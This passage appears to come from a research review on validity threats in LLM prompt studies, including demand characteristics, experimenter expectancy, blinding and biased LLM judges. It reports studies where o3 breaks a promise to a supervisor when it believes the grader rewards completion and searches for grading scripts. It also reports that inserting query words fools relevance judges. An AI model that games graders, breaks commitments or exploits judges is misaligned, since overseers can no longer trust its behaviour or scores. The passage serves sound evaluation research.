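The concept of demand characteristics can apply to a model even if the model doesn't share the motives of Orne's subjects, such as wanting to help science. Its answers may still depend on cues about what a study is looking for. This can happen in three ways, each of which requires something different of the model.

| How the aim reaches the answer | What the model needs | Evidence that would show it |
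|---|---|---|
| The prompt states it | The ability to follow instructions | Conduct changes when the instruction changes |
| The model infers it from cues | Knowledge that links a cue to an expected result | Conduct changes with cues that don't ask for anything |
| Training has rewarded guessing what a grader wants | Beliefs about the grader and a tendency to act on them | Conduct follows the grader's supposed preference when the user or developer wants something else |

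Most prompt studies with a circular rubric fit the first row, since the model doesn't have to guess what the rubric rewards. Calling this a demand characteristic is accurate but adds little to the diagnosis. The effects in the other two rows matter more because they could raise scores on criteria the prompt never mentions.

### Naming the experiment

If a prompt names a famous experiment, a model that has read about it can produce the expected result without being told how to behave. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested this with Solomon Asch's study of conformity, in which several actors give the same wrong answer to an easy question about the length of lines. Real participants go along with the group about 37% of the time.

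In Bose's version, the model reads the wrong answers of five scripted participants before giving its own. One system prompt presents this as a routine group task, and another tells the model that it is taking part in a replication of the Asch conformity experiment. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B conformed in none of 120 trials with the routine prompt, but in 83.3% of trials when the prompt named the experiment. In many of these conforming answers, the model stated the correct length and then gave the group's answer anyway, so it had not simply misread the question.

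The effect was far from universal. Two Llama models conformed less than 1% of the time with either prompt. Naming the experiment also failed to make gpt-oss-120B show the sunk-cost effect, people's tendency to continue a bad project because they have already spent money on it, so that model does not always supply the textbook result. The materials included a statement that abandoning the project was the cheaper choice, however, which may explain why the effect did not appear.

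When Bose replaced the lines with invented strings of symbols, naming the experiment still raised conformity in gpt-oss-120B from 0% to 39.2%. The model therefore wasn't only repeating a memorised passage about lines. But the label included the word "conformity", which a model could treat as an instruction to conform without recognising the experiment.

Bose also added one-sentence personalities to the prompt, which have the same fault as the compassion studies. The agreeable character "values group harmony highly", while the disagreeable one is "comfortable disagreeing with others". Combined with the experiment's name, the agreeable sentence raised Llama 3.3 70B's conformity from 0.4% to 46.2%, and the disagreeable one eliminated conformity in all three models. Bose notes that these sentences overlap with the behaviour being scored, and treats the results as effects of an instruction rather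 than of a personality.

### Cues about gender and price

Many tests of gender bias reveal their subject through their wording. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, asked whether this changes the result. They gave six open models short texts about people with physical attributes such as long hair or a moustache, and measured the probability of "he", "she" and "they". They varied whether the text mentioned gender and whether it contained an instruction. One version began "The word that immediately comes to mind", and another replaced "word" with "gendered pronoun".

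To measure the shift between two versions, they added up the changes in the three pronouns' shares and halved the total:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{g} \left|P_1(g) - P_2(g)\right|$$

If "he" falls from 60% to 20%, "they" rises from 20% to 60% and "she" stays at 20%, the shift is (0.4 + 0.4 + 0) / 2 = 0.4. The average shift was about 0.5 for most of the models, where 1 means the two sets of answers have nothing in common. Llama-3.1-8B changed much less. In most models, mentions of gender had more effect than instructions.

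The direction of the change is more informative than its size. When the text looked more like a bias test, "they" became more likely and "he" less likely, as expected if the models had learned what a good answer to such a test looks like. If the models had responded literally to the words "gendered pronoun", "they" should have become less likely, since it is the only one of the three pronouns that doesn't indicate a gender. When Gao and Kreiss also added mentions of gender to two published bias benchmarks, the scores shifted and sometimes reversed direction.

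Gao and Kreiss show that a cue can change a measurement, but they do not conclude that the models knew they were being tested. Text that discusses gender explicitly may contain "they" more often than other text does, and a model that has learned this pattern would produce the same shift without inferring the purpose of the test.

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found that a model may infer something quite different from what the researchers want. They used GPT-4o-mini to simulate shoppers deciding whether to buy 40 grocery products at prices from zero to twice the normal price. Each prompt gave a single price and did not mention an experiment. Demand fell as the price rose among about 1,000 real people who answered similar questions, but among the simulated shoppers it rose at first and then fell.

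The experiment was supposed to change only the product's current price, but the model appeared to infer other details of the scenario from it. When Gui and Toubia set a higher price, the model gave higher figures for what the shopper had paid last time and for the price of the competing product.

Gui and Toubia then told the models that the price had been drawn at random and that the customer didn't know this. Errors fell by 1% to more than 60%, depending on the model. However, the new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert who predicts customers' behaviour, which may explain some of the improvement.

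A human subject who isn't told the purpose of a study still has the rest of their life as context, but a model has only its prompt. A prompt about compassion may suggest a counselling service or a vulnerable user, and the model may answer more carefully for that reason rather than because of the philosophy in the prompt.

### When training rewards pleasing the grader

Developers improve many models by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This could teach a model to do the task well, or to work out what the grader rewards and produce that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, both approaches produce the same answers.

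Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deceptive behaviour, worked with OpenAI to separate them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of copies of the same model to hold opposite beliefs. One copy in each pair was trained on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same task and prompt.

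The measure is the difference in how often the two copies show a behaviour $f$. If $R$ is that rate, $G$ the grader and $D$ the developer, then

$$\text{gap} = R(G \text{ wants } f,\; D \text{ does not}) - R(D \text{ wants } f,\; G \text{ does not})$$

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preferences. The documents have to describe both the grader's preferences and the users', because a model that learns only the grader's may infer that users share them. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favoured a certain style of code, inferred that the leadership favoured it too, and adopted it.

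In the test of honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool and then finds that it can't finish its coding task without it. Højmark and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted completion | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty | Gap |
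|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke the promise at about the 87% rate before it learned anything from the documents, so the 9% is the striking figure. The model became honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though its documents described a leadership that wanted the task finished. A safety test that obviously scores honesty could produce the same good behaviour, which might disappear when the model thinks nobody is scoring.

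The late version also had a larger gap than the early one in a second test that tempted the models to falsify a report. In tests of harmless coding habits, such as which quotation marks to use, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. The gaps changed much less when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and the leadership. This makes it unlikely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents.

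To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120B, one to please users, one the grader and one the leadership. The method mostly identified whom each version was trained to please, but in three of four test sets the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They also tested a version that Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained to cheat on coding tests. Its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

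All the evidence for a trend comes from one training run, and the researchers had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked. If the method finds no gap in a new model, the reason may be that the documents failed to change its beliefs. But the result for o3 is strong evidence that a model can behave well because of what it believes the grader rewards.

Apollo Research and OpenAI had already used the earliest and latest of these versions in a study of scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate. Demand characteristics offer a simpler explanation, which requires no hidden goal, for why the models reason so much about their graders. Their training data describes evaluations, reasoning about graders often earns a higher score, and reinforcement learning strengthens behavior that scores well. This explanation isn't conclusive, because both versions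 sometimes searched for their grading scripts, and a model that does this could be scheming or just trying to raise its score. The tests also all resembled evaluations, so they can't show whether the reasoning would stop in ordinary use.

Beliefs about grading may also affect behavior that has little to do with earning a score. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* describes an experiment on Qwen3.6-27B, a small open model. The researchers measured the difference between the model's internal activity when a prompt said that a script would check the answer and when it said that a human would evaluate it. Adding that difference to the model's activity made it choose violent actions more often in simulated scenarios, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The researchers see no reason why an automatic grader would reward killing someone, so they suspect that the steering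 causes a broader change in the character the model adopts.

The result needs a better control. A reader of the post repeated some of the tests with a random change of the same size. In a scenario where the model could leak confidential information, it leaked 94% of the time with the random change in one direction and 48% in the other, a difference nearly as large as the grading change produced. The evidence was stronger in the scenario involving murder, where the rates were 14% and 84% with the grading change and 54% and 36% with the random one.

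### Is this only instruction following?

Models follow instructions and continue a text as similar texts usually continue. These two tendencies can explain much of this evidence without demand characteristics. A model told to be compassionate writes compassionately, a model that reads about conformity conforms, and a passage about gendered pronouns resembles other passages in which careful writers use "they". This explanation is correct for a compassion prompt whose outputs are scored on compassion.

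Bose proposes a test that could settle what explains the Asch result. A researcher would run the conformity task but tell the model that it was taking part in a study of anchoring, the tendency to base an estimate on a number one has just seen. If the model still conformed, it would seem to have recognised the real experiment. If its answers shifted towards anchoring, it was following the false description. Nobody has yet reported results from this test.

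Instruction following explains the broken promises less well. Both copies of o3 received the same prompt, so a difference in instructions can't explain why only one of the late copies usually broke its promise. Even if the invented documents worked like instructions, as the sceptic could argue, each copy's documents contained two opposite preferences, and obedience alone doesn't explain why the late version sided with the grader rather than with the company's leadership.

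In prompt studies, a model that infers what is being tested can appear to have improved more broadly than it has. For example, it might recognise a compassion prompt followed by a risky request as a safety test, and then warn about dangers, state its limits and suggest professional help, although the prompt asked for none of these. Its scores would rise even on criteria that don't overlap with the prompt, which would otherwise be good evidence that the improvement had spread beyond the prompt's wording.

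Researchers could separate the two accounts by changing the signs of testing while keeping the instruction the same. Suppose a compassion prompt raises the average score from 60 to 75 on requests from a well-known benchmark. The researchers then reword the requests to look like messages from real users. If the score still rises from 60 to 75, the prompt works as an instruction wherever it appears. If it rises only to 65, 10 of the 15 points depended on the request looking like a test.

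Such a disguise may be hard to achieve with capable models. When Højmark and colleagues stated a grader's preference in the prompt, some models treated it as a trap and did what the user or the company wanted instead, much like Orne's subjects who overcorrected. That was one reason they instilled the beliefs through training. Most researchers can't retrain the models they study, so they have to rely on rewording. The contemplative studies took their safety requests from published benchmarks and didn't make this comparison, so nobody knows how much of their gains depended on the requests looking like tests.

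## Experimenter expectancy and blinded scoring

Demand characteristics can bias a result when subjects pick up what the researchers are looking for. Researchers' expectations can bias a result even if the subjects never guess them, by influencing the subjects, the scoring or the analysis. Psychologists call this experimenter expectancy. Prompt studies are vulnerable to it because the same few people often write the prompt, write the rubric and read the answers.

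### Rats labelled bright and dull

In *The Effect of Experimenter Bias on the Performance of the Albino Rat* (1963), Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode gave twelve psychology students five rats each to train in a simple maze. They told half the students that their rats came from a strain bred to be good at mazes, and the other half that theirs came from a dull strain. In fact, all sixty were ordinary laboratory rats, labeled at random.

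The students gave each rat ten runs a day for five days. The "bright" rats averaged 2.32 correct runs a day and the "dull" ones 1.54. The "dull" rats refused to leave the starting point on 29% of runs, compared with 11% for the "bright" ones. Students with "bright" rats also found them more likeable and said they handled them more gently.

Gentle handling may have made the rats calmer and quicker to learn. But the students also kept the scores, and some may have scored doubtful runs generously. Theodore Barber and Maurice Silver raised this objection in a 1968 review of 31 studies of experimenter expectancy. They concluded that most had not clearly shown the effect. Where it did appear, they suspected that experimenters had often misjudged, misrecorded or invented data without changing how the subjects behaved. Rosenthal and Donald Rubin replied in 1978 with a review of 345 studies, in which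 the average effect was about 0.7 standard deviations but varied widely between types of experiment.

### Children labelled as about to bloom

Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson tested the idea in a California primary school. As they report in *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968), they gave the pupils an intelligence test and told teachers that it could identify children who were about to make unusual progress. They named about a fifth of the pupils, whom they had picked at random. Eight months later, the named children had gained an average of 12.2 IQ points and the others 8.4.

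Most of the advantage came from the two youngest grades. Named first-graders gained 27.4 points, compared with 12.0 for the other first-graders, and named second-graders gained 16.5, compared with 7.0. In the four older grades, the named children gained hardly more than the rest. Only 19 of the 65 named children were in the first two grades, so a few odd scores could have produced much of the result.

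Odd scores were common. Robert Thorndike, a testing expert, pointed out that the pupils in one first-grade class had started with an average reasoning IQ of about 31, so low that they could hardly have attended an ordinary school. The test evidently didn't work for children that young, so large gains on it mean little.

In 1984, Stephen Raudenbush combined 18 experiments of this kind and found an average effect on IQ of only about 0.11 standard deviations. The effect was larger when teachers had known their pupils for two weeks or less before receiving the false information. Teachers who knew their pupils better seem to have trusted their own judgement. Expectations apparently matter most when people have little other information, and the same may be true of a grader scoring a borderline answer.

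### Walking speed and the stopwatch

Neither of these experiments could cleanly separate a change in the subjects from a change in the scoring. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues did so in *Behavioral Priming* (2012) by measuring the same behaviour in two ways. They were trying to repeat a well-known 1996 experiment in which John Bargh and colleagues had students unscramble sentences containing words associated with old age. Those students then walked down a corridor more slowly than others. Doyen and colleagues timed 120 participants with infrared sensors and found no such effect.

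They then ran the experiment again with 50 participants and ten experimenters. They told half of the experimenters that the words would slow people down, and the other half that the words would speed people up. The sensors showed that the words slowed people down only when the experimenter expected it. The experimenters also timed people with stopwatches, and those who expected faster walking recorded it, although the sensors showed no real change.

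The expectation therefore seems to have affected both how people walked and how experimenters timed them. With only about a dozen people in each group, the size of either effect is uncertain. Bargh objected that the experimenter in his own study hadn't known who had seen the words, and that the new procedure differed from his in other ways. If he is right, expectancy doesn't explain the 1996 result, but the stopwatch readings still show that an expectation can distort even a simple measurement.

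### Where expectations enter a prompt study

A researcher's expectations can affect how they word a prompt and everything done with the model's answers afterwards. They can't influence the model through tone of voice or gentle handling, because software sends it the same written prompt whatever the researcher hopes to find.

A team that believes compassion makes models safer might write a careful prompt about compassion and give the baseline model no prompt. Because the team considers compassion part of safety, it might also list compassion near the top of the rubric's qualities of a good answer. The belief being tested would then have shaped both the treatment and the measure.

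Next, researchers choose a judge, and their choice can decide the result. Rao and Callison-Burch found a clear gap between two research systems with one judge but not with another. A team that tries both judges and keeps the one that shows the clearer gap has partly chosen its finding. Shi and colleagues avoided this by choosing, from five versions of their judge's prompt, the one that agreed best with human raters, regardless of which condition it might favour.

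The team then reads some answers and decides the rubric is inadequate. The compassionate answers often suggest talking to a friend, which seems helpful, so they add a criterion for it. They also drop the brevity criterion because it penalises answers that everyone on the team likes. Each change is defensible, but together they make the rubric favour whatever the intervention prompt produces.

Repeated revision also gives chance more opportunities. If a prompt has no effect, a single test at the usual 5% threshold will wrongly find one 5% of the time. Over ten independent tests, the probability of at least one false finding is

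$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

Ten versions of a rubric applied to the same answers aren't independent, so the true figure would be below 40% but still above 5%.

Finally, the team chooses examples to print. Suppose the prompt makes the answer clearly better for 15 requests out of 100, clearly worse for 15, and no different for the rest. Printing three examples from the first 15 would make readers think the prompt had produced a large improvement. The contemplative pilot's examples had this weakness.

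All of this can happen without dishonesty. A team can prevent most of it by finalizing the rubric, the judge and the analysis before anyone reads an answer written under the intervention prompt. If the rubric needs changes, the team can revise it on one set of answers and run the study on another. It can also choose the printed examples at random. The scoring can still be biased, and the standard remedy for that is blinding.

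### What blinding is worth in medical trials

Doctors who assess patients in a trial may know who received the new treatment and hope that it works. To find out how much this matters, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues collected trials in which two sets of assessors rated the same outcome (*Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*, 2013). One set knew which treatment each patient had received, and the other did not.

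Their main analysis covers 16 trials with 2,854 patients, on conditions such as angina, Parkinson's disease and facial wrinkles. The blinded assessors' scores gave an average treatment effect of 0.34 standard deviations. The unblinded assessors' scores gave an effect 0.23 standard deviations larger, an exaggeration of 68%, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 14% to 230%.

The bias varied widely. In six of the 16 trials, the unblinded assessors were no more optimistic than the blinded ones. The bias was greatest in a trial of two wrinkle fillers, where the effect was 0.47 according to blinded assessors and 1.57 according to unblinded ones. But the blinded assessors in that trial worked from photographs, while the others had treated the patients themselves and examined them in person, so knowledge of the treatment wasn't the only difference. In the six trials where both sets of assessors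 used the same type of procedure, the average exaggeration was 0.09, and the interval included zero, compared with an average of 0.30 in the other ten. The groups are too small to show whether the procedure caused this difference.

The same team's earlier paper, *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012), covered yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient has improved. Unblinded assessors exaggerated odds ratios (the odds of an outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it) by 36% on average. Yet in the trials with available data, blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of assessments, and the bias came from misclassifying a median of only 3% of patients.

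A few errors can distort a result this much if they all favour the same side. Suppose a judge scores 100 answers from each condition, and exactly 50 in each group are safe. It wrongly passes three unsafe answers from the intervention and wrongly fails three safe ones from the baseline. The judge is right about 194 of 200 answers, or 97%, but its scores show 53% safe answers with the prompt and 47% without it. Researchers usually defend an LLM judge by citing its agreement with human raters, but even very high agreement doesn't rule out this kind of bias. The scale in the wrinkle trial also had high published agreement (0.87, where 1 is perfect).

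### The study that found no difference

Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, came to a very different result. Their study, known as MetaBLIND, used 142 meta-analyses containing 1,153 trials. A meta-analysis pools trials that address the same question, and each of these included some trials with blinding and some without. The researchers compared the two kinds within each meta-analysis:

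$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{odds ratio in unblinded trials}}{\text{odds ratio in blinded trials}}$$

The researchers coded the results so that an odds ratio below 1 means the treatment helped. A ratio below 1 therefore means that unblinded trials reported larger benefits. For assessors of subjective outcomes, the ratio was 1.01, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.18, based on 397 trials. Outcomes that were more subjective didn't show more bias. The researchers had not expected this, and still advise blinding wherever feasible.

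*Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* reached a similar result to MetaBLIND. It compared 858 trials and found a ratio of 1.00 for blinding the assessors of harm, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.07.

### How both results can hold

Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared two assessments within the same trial, whereas MetaBLIND compared different trials. Trials without blinding may differ from blinded trials in ways that hide the bias. For example, they may admit a broader range of patients, who benefit less from the treatment.

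Suppose a treatment has an odds ratio of 0.70 in tightly controlled trials with blinded assessors. In looser trials with a broader range of patients, the true odds ratio is 0.82, but unblinded assessors exaggerate the benefit, which multiplies the odds ratio by 0.85. The measured odds ratio in those trials is then 0.82 × 0.85, or about 0.70. The ratio of the two groups' odds ratios is about 1, even though every unblinded trial is biased. Moustgaard and colleagues accept that something like this could have happened, but they expect other flaws in unblinded trials to make blinding look more important than it is.

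Blinding can also fail when an assessor works out who received the treatment, and the published report will still describe the trial as blinded. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials in which they knew this had happened, including cases where X-rays showed the ceramic material used in the experimental treatment. Their estimate is therefore closer to the effect of successful blinding. MetaBLIND mostly had to rely on what trials reported, and if many of those blinds had failed, the trials reported as blinded would look like the unblinded ones.

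The results are also closer than the averages suggest. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* expresses the 36% exaggeration as a ratio of 0.64, with an interval from 0.43 to 0.96. MetaBLIND's interval starts at 0.86, so a true ratio between 0.86 and 0.96, or an exaggeration of 4% to 14%, would fit both.

Comparisons between blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trial are better evidence that knowing the treatment can bias an assessor, because little else differs between the two assessments. A later review, *The impact of blinding on trial results*, rates the evidence within trials as moderately certain and the evidence between trials as less certain. But few trials use both kinds of assessor, and those that do may be unusual. MetaBLIND is a good reason not to assume that every unblinded study exaggerates by 36% or 68%.

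In a prompt study, researchers can easily use the stronger design by having the same LLM judge score the same answers twice, with and without the name of the condition, and comparing the marks. A human assessor might remember the first round, but an LLM judge starts each scoring with only the text in its input.

### What a judge may be told

The word "blinded" doesn't specify what was hidden from the grader. In *ContextAdapt* (2026), three LLM judges scored answers without being told which model had written them. This is a sensible precaution when a study compares models, since a judge might favour a well-known model. In a prompt study, the same model usually writes the answers in both conditions, so hiding its name doesn't conceal which prompt was used.

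Several other facts can reach a judge through its instructions or through the material it scores:

| What the judge is told | How this could bias the marks |
|---|---|
| The condition, such as "baseline" or "compassion prompt" | Marks may follow what such a condition would be expected to produce |
| The system prompt behind the answer | It reveals the condition and shows the judge which words to look for |
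| The hypothesis | It states which condition ought to win |
| The consequences of the verdict | Marks may become more lenient or more severe |

A study can withhold all four, and its report should list what it withheld. Medical researchers don't always give this detail either. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* reviewed 52 trials, of which 18 relied on assessors' ratings. All 18 reported that the assessors were blind to the treatment, but five didn't explain how this was done.

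Withholding the system prompt from the judge can make some evaluations unfair, such as tests of how well a model follows instructions. If the system prompt limits the model to one sentence, a judge that can't see this limit may mark the answer down for being short. But a prompt study tests whether answers are better by a standard that applies to both conditions, and the judge can apply that standard without seeing the system prompt.

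*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) measures how much a given piece of information affects a judge's verdict. It adds a short explanation of unfamiliar terms to a user's request, chosen so that the correct safety verdict stays the same, and counts how often the judge's verdict flips. Researchers could use the same count to measure the effect of a condition label, which shouldn't change the verdict either.

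The direction of the changed verdicts matters as well as their number. Suppose telling the judge the condition changes its verdict on 20 of 100 intervention answers. If ten change from fail to pass and ten from pass to fail, the pass rate stays the same, although the judge has become less reliable. If 18 change to a pass and two to a fail, the pass rate rises by 16 percentage points, and in a study that showed the judge the label, that rise would look like an effect of the prompt.

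### Telling the judge what is at stake

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of "stakes signalling", which means telling a judge model what its verdict would lead to. They had three judge models label 1,520 answers, ranging from plainly safe to plainly harmful, as safe or unsafe. The judge's system prompt was either a single neutral sentence or the same sentence followed by a short notice. Depending on the version, the notice said that low-scoring models would be retrained, that they would be permanently shut down, or that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users.

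The answers stayed exactly the same, so any consistent change in the verdicts had to come from the judge's prompt. The largest changes on the main safety benchmark, HarmBench, were for borderline answers, such as one that explains which household chemicals react with each other but leaves out the safety advice. This is the percentage of the 150 borderline answers that each judge called unsafe:

| Judge | No notice | Retraining | Shutdown | Wide deployment |
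|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 33.1 | 26.0 | 30.8 | 23.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 31.3 |

All nine figures with a notice are lower than the figure without one. The biggest drop, 9.8 points, means that DeepSeek-R1 passed about 15 more borderline answers. It occurred when the notice promised wide deployment. Gupta and colleagues had predicted that this notice would make judges stricter, because it offered a reward instead of a threat.

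The effect was much weaker elsewhere. HarmBench and a second safety benchmark, WildGuard, together give 72 comparisons between a notice and the baseline. In the detailed results, judges became more lenient in 46 of these, stricter in 16 and neither in ten. Each judge shifted towards leniency under each notice, by an average of 0.3 to 2.6 points across all types of answer. The paper's summary gives higher averages, from 2.2 to 3.5 points, which don't match its detailed results.

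The experiment also lacks a placebo. Each notice began with "IMPORTANT CONTEXT", and the baseline had no notice. Threats and promises both made the judges more lenient, which could mean that any urgent notice has this effect. A notice of the same length about the file format of the results, for example, would help separate the effect of an urgent notice from the effect of its content. Gupta and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-R1 at a temperature of 0.6, so some of its verdicts would have changed on a second run even without a notice.

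DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. Gupta and colleagues searched this reasoning for words such as "retrain", "consequence" and "production", which could show that the notice had influenced the verdict. They found none in 4,560 judgements and concluded that reading a judge's reasoning won't reveal the bias. But a count of zero is suspicious, because a model discussing dangerous chemicals might well write "consequence" or "production" for ordinary reasons. The search may have missed things.

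In a prompt study, a notice to the judge about consequences for the model would normally apply to both conditions, so it wouldn't favour one as directly as a condition label would. It could still distort the comparison if one condition has more borderline answers. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are borderline at baseline, but only 10 of 100 under the intervention prompt. If the notice leads the judge to rate an extra 10% of borderline answers as safe, the judge will report four fewer unsafe answers at baseline and one fewer under the prompt. The prompt's benefit will then look three percentage points smaller than it is. Telling the judge nothing about what will happen to the model avoids this distortion.

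### When the answer reveals the condition

Withholding every label doesn't blind the scorer if the answer itself shows where it came from. The ceramic material on the X-rays identified the treated patients, whatever the assessors had been told. In the contemplative pilot, answers that offered "contemplative perspectives" or spoke of "shared humanity" were just as easy to recognise.

Surgeons have sometimes solved this problem at the source. Hróbjartsson and colleagues cite a study that digitally altered X-rays of hip fractures to hide the type of implant. Researchers can do something similar with text by removing revealing words before grading. They first need to know whether the answers are recognisable, and they can find out by asking a separate grader to guess the condition:

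1. Take equal numbers of answers from the two conditions, remove the labels and shuffle them.
2. Show the grader both system prompts and ask which one, or neither, was behind each answer. If the baseline has no prompt, describe it that way.
3. Compare the share of correct guesses with the share expected by chance.

The grader that guesses the condition should be separate from the judge that scores, because asking the judge to guess would draw its attention to the condition. The guessing grader should also be at least as capable as the judge, because a stronger model might be able to tell the conditions apart even if a weaker one can't.

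With 50 answers from each condition, a grader with no useful information will be right about 50% of the time. The result will vary by chance, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05$$

A result between about 40% and 60% is consistent with guessing. A result of 90% is eight standard errors above chance, which means the scoring was not actually blind.

A simple model makes the percentages easier to interpret. Suppose the grader recognises a share $k$ of the answers with certainty and guesses the rest at random. Its accuracy $a$ is then

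$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = 2a - 1$$

An accuracy of 90% means the grader recognised 80% of the answers. An accuracy of 60% would mean it recognised 20%, but with only 100 answers that result could also be luck. With 400 answers, the standard error falls to 2.5 points, and 60% would be clear evidence that some answers reveal their condition.

With two conditions, a grader who guesses the condition correctly 10% of the time is as poorly blinded as one who is right 90% of the time, because the grader can still tell the groups apart and has only swapped their names. Chance accuracy depends on the number of conditions. The contemplative pilot had seven, so a grader with no information would be right about 14% of the time, and an accuracy of 50% would show that many answers were recognisable.

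### What a failed blind means

A grader might also guess correctly which answers came from the intervention because the prompt worked. If a prompt about compassion leads the model to warn people about dangerous drug combinations, a grader could identify the intervention answers by their warnings. Drug trials have the same problem, because patients who recover may guess that they received the real drug. Accurate guesses show that the scoring wasn't blind, but not that the scores are wrong.

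Asking the grader to quote the words that decided each guess helps separate these cases. If it mostly quotes phrases such as "I want to meet it with compassion", the answers are recognisable by their style. If it quotes the warning about warfarin and ibuprofen, they are recognisable by content that a good rubric should reward. The quoted words may not be what actually decided the guess, so researchers should check by deleting them and running the test again.

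Researchers can also test whether knowing the condition changes the judge's scores. The judge scores every answer twice, once labelled "baseline" and once labelled "compassion prompt", regardless of which prompt produced it. If the same answers average 70 with the first label and 76 with the second, changing the label raised the average by six points. This test isolates the effect of knowing the condition better than the medical comparison of blinded and unblinded assessors, because the judge, the rubric and the answers are the same both times.

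If the labels make no difference to the scores, expectations about each condition probably aren't biasing the judge. But even a judge given no information about the study, its prompts or its purpose may reward the wrong answers, because the word "compassion" appears in both the second ibuprofen reply and the rubric.

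## How LLM judges give credit for words

A word that appears in both the rubric and the answer distorts the score only if the judge gives credit for it. Researchers can test this by adding such words to text that doesn't deserve a good score. Most of these tests come from search, where an LLM judge grades how well a passage answers a query, so the query's words take the place of rubric terms.

### Query words in meaningless text

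*LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) was the first clear demonstration that LLM judges give credit for words. It used 4,222 passages that search systems had returned for 129 TREC queries. Human assessors had already graded each passage from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). Nine models graded the same passages: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, two Claude 3 models from Anthropic, two Llama 3 models from Meta and two Command-R models from Cohere.

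The best LLM judges agreed with the assessors about as well as people agree with each other, but most rated too many passages relevant. The assessors rated 33% of the passages relevant, meaning a grade of 2 or 3. GPT-4o rated 32% to 41% relevant, depending on its prompt, and Command-R+ rated 70% to 84%.

The passages that models wrongly accepted tended to contain the query's words. Those GPT-4 wrongly accepted contained 80% of the words on average, compared with 69% for those it rightly rejected. One wrongly accepted passage, for the query "business architect role definition", was a string of questions and headings that included the query itself but never explained what a business architect does.

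To test whether the words caused the errors, Alaofi and colleagues made passages of 100 random English words, one for each of 53 queries. They inserted either the whole query or its separate words at random places. They did the same with real passages that both the assessors and the model had called irrelevant. None of the insertions answered a query, so the right grade was always 0.

With the simplest of three prompts, GPT-4 graded about 26% of the random passages "perfectly relevant" when they contained the whole query. That is about 14 passages, so the rate is imprecise, but a careful reader would have rejected them all. GPT-4 overrated random passages less often when they contained only scattered query words, or when they contained the whole query but the prompt was longer. It overrated real but irrelevant passages more often, though usually only with a grade of 1. Most of the other models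 also overrated passages to some degree. GPT-4o did better, especially on random text.

The simple prompt had agreed well with the human assessors, so a check of overall agreement would not have revealed the problem.

Another of their tests comes closer to a circular rubric. The researchers began each passage with "The passage is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer". They meant this to manipulate the judge, but it is also, word for word, the rubric's definition of a grade of 3. All the larger models except Command-R+ still gave every random passage a 0. They made some errors on the real passages, but fewer than when the query was inserted. A capable judge can apparently tell that a claim to meet the rubric is false, at least when the rest of the text is gibberish.

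### Newer judges

A follow-up by Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues, *On the Use of LLMs for Relevance Labelling* (2026), uses the same nine models, so it can't show whether what they call "gullibility" has shrunk. The researchers used the models' grades to score 163 search systems submitted to TREC. Nearly all the systems scored higher than they did with human grades, and older systems that match keywords gained almost twice as much as neural ones.

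Much of that difference arose because weaker systems return more irrelevant passages for a lenient judge to accept. When the researchers compared 13 keyword systems with 5 neural systems of similar quality, the gap was smaller but remained with every judge except GPT-4o, which favoured the neural systems. Five neural systems are too few for a firm conclusion, but the same pattern in a prompt study would favour the condition whose prompt supplied the judge's words.

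Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, tested two newer open models. Inserting the query in English raised the false-positive rate of GPT-OSS-20B from 22% to 27% and that of Qwen3-32B from 26% to 38%, though elsewhere the paper gives lower starting rates of 19% and 23%. The researchers also tried using a model to filter out attempts to manipulate the judge. The filter generally failed to recognise inserted queries as manipulation, because a passage that mentions the query looks normal, as would an answer that echoes its prompt.

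In all these tests the inserted words carried no answer. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, also tried the reverse, an answer without the words. They added one sentence to the start of irrelevant passages and had four small open models grade the result. For the query "do goldfish grow", the three versions worked like this:

| Sentence added | Grades |
|---|---|
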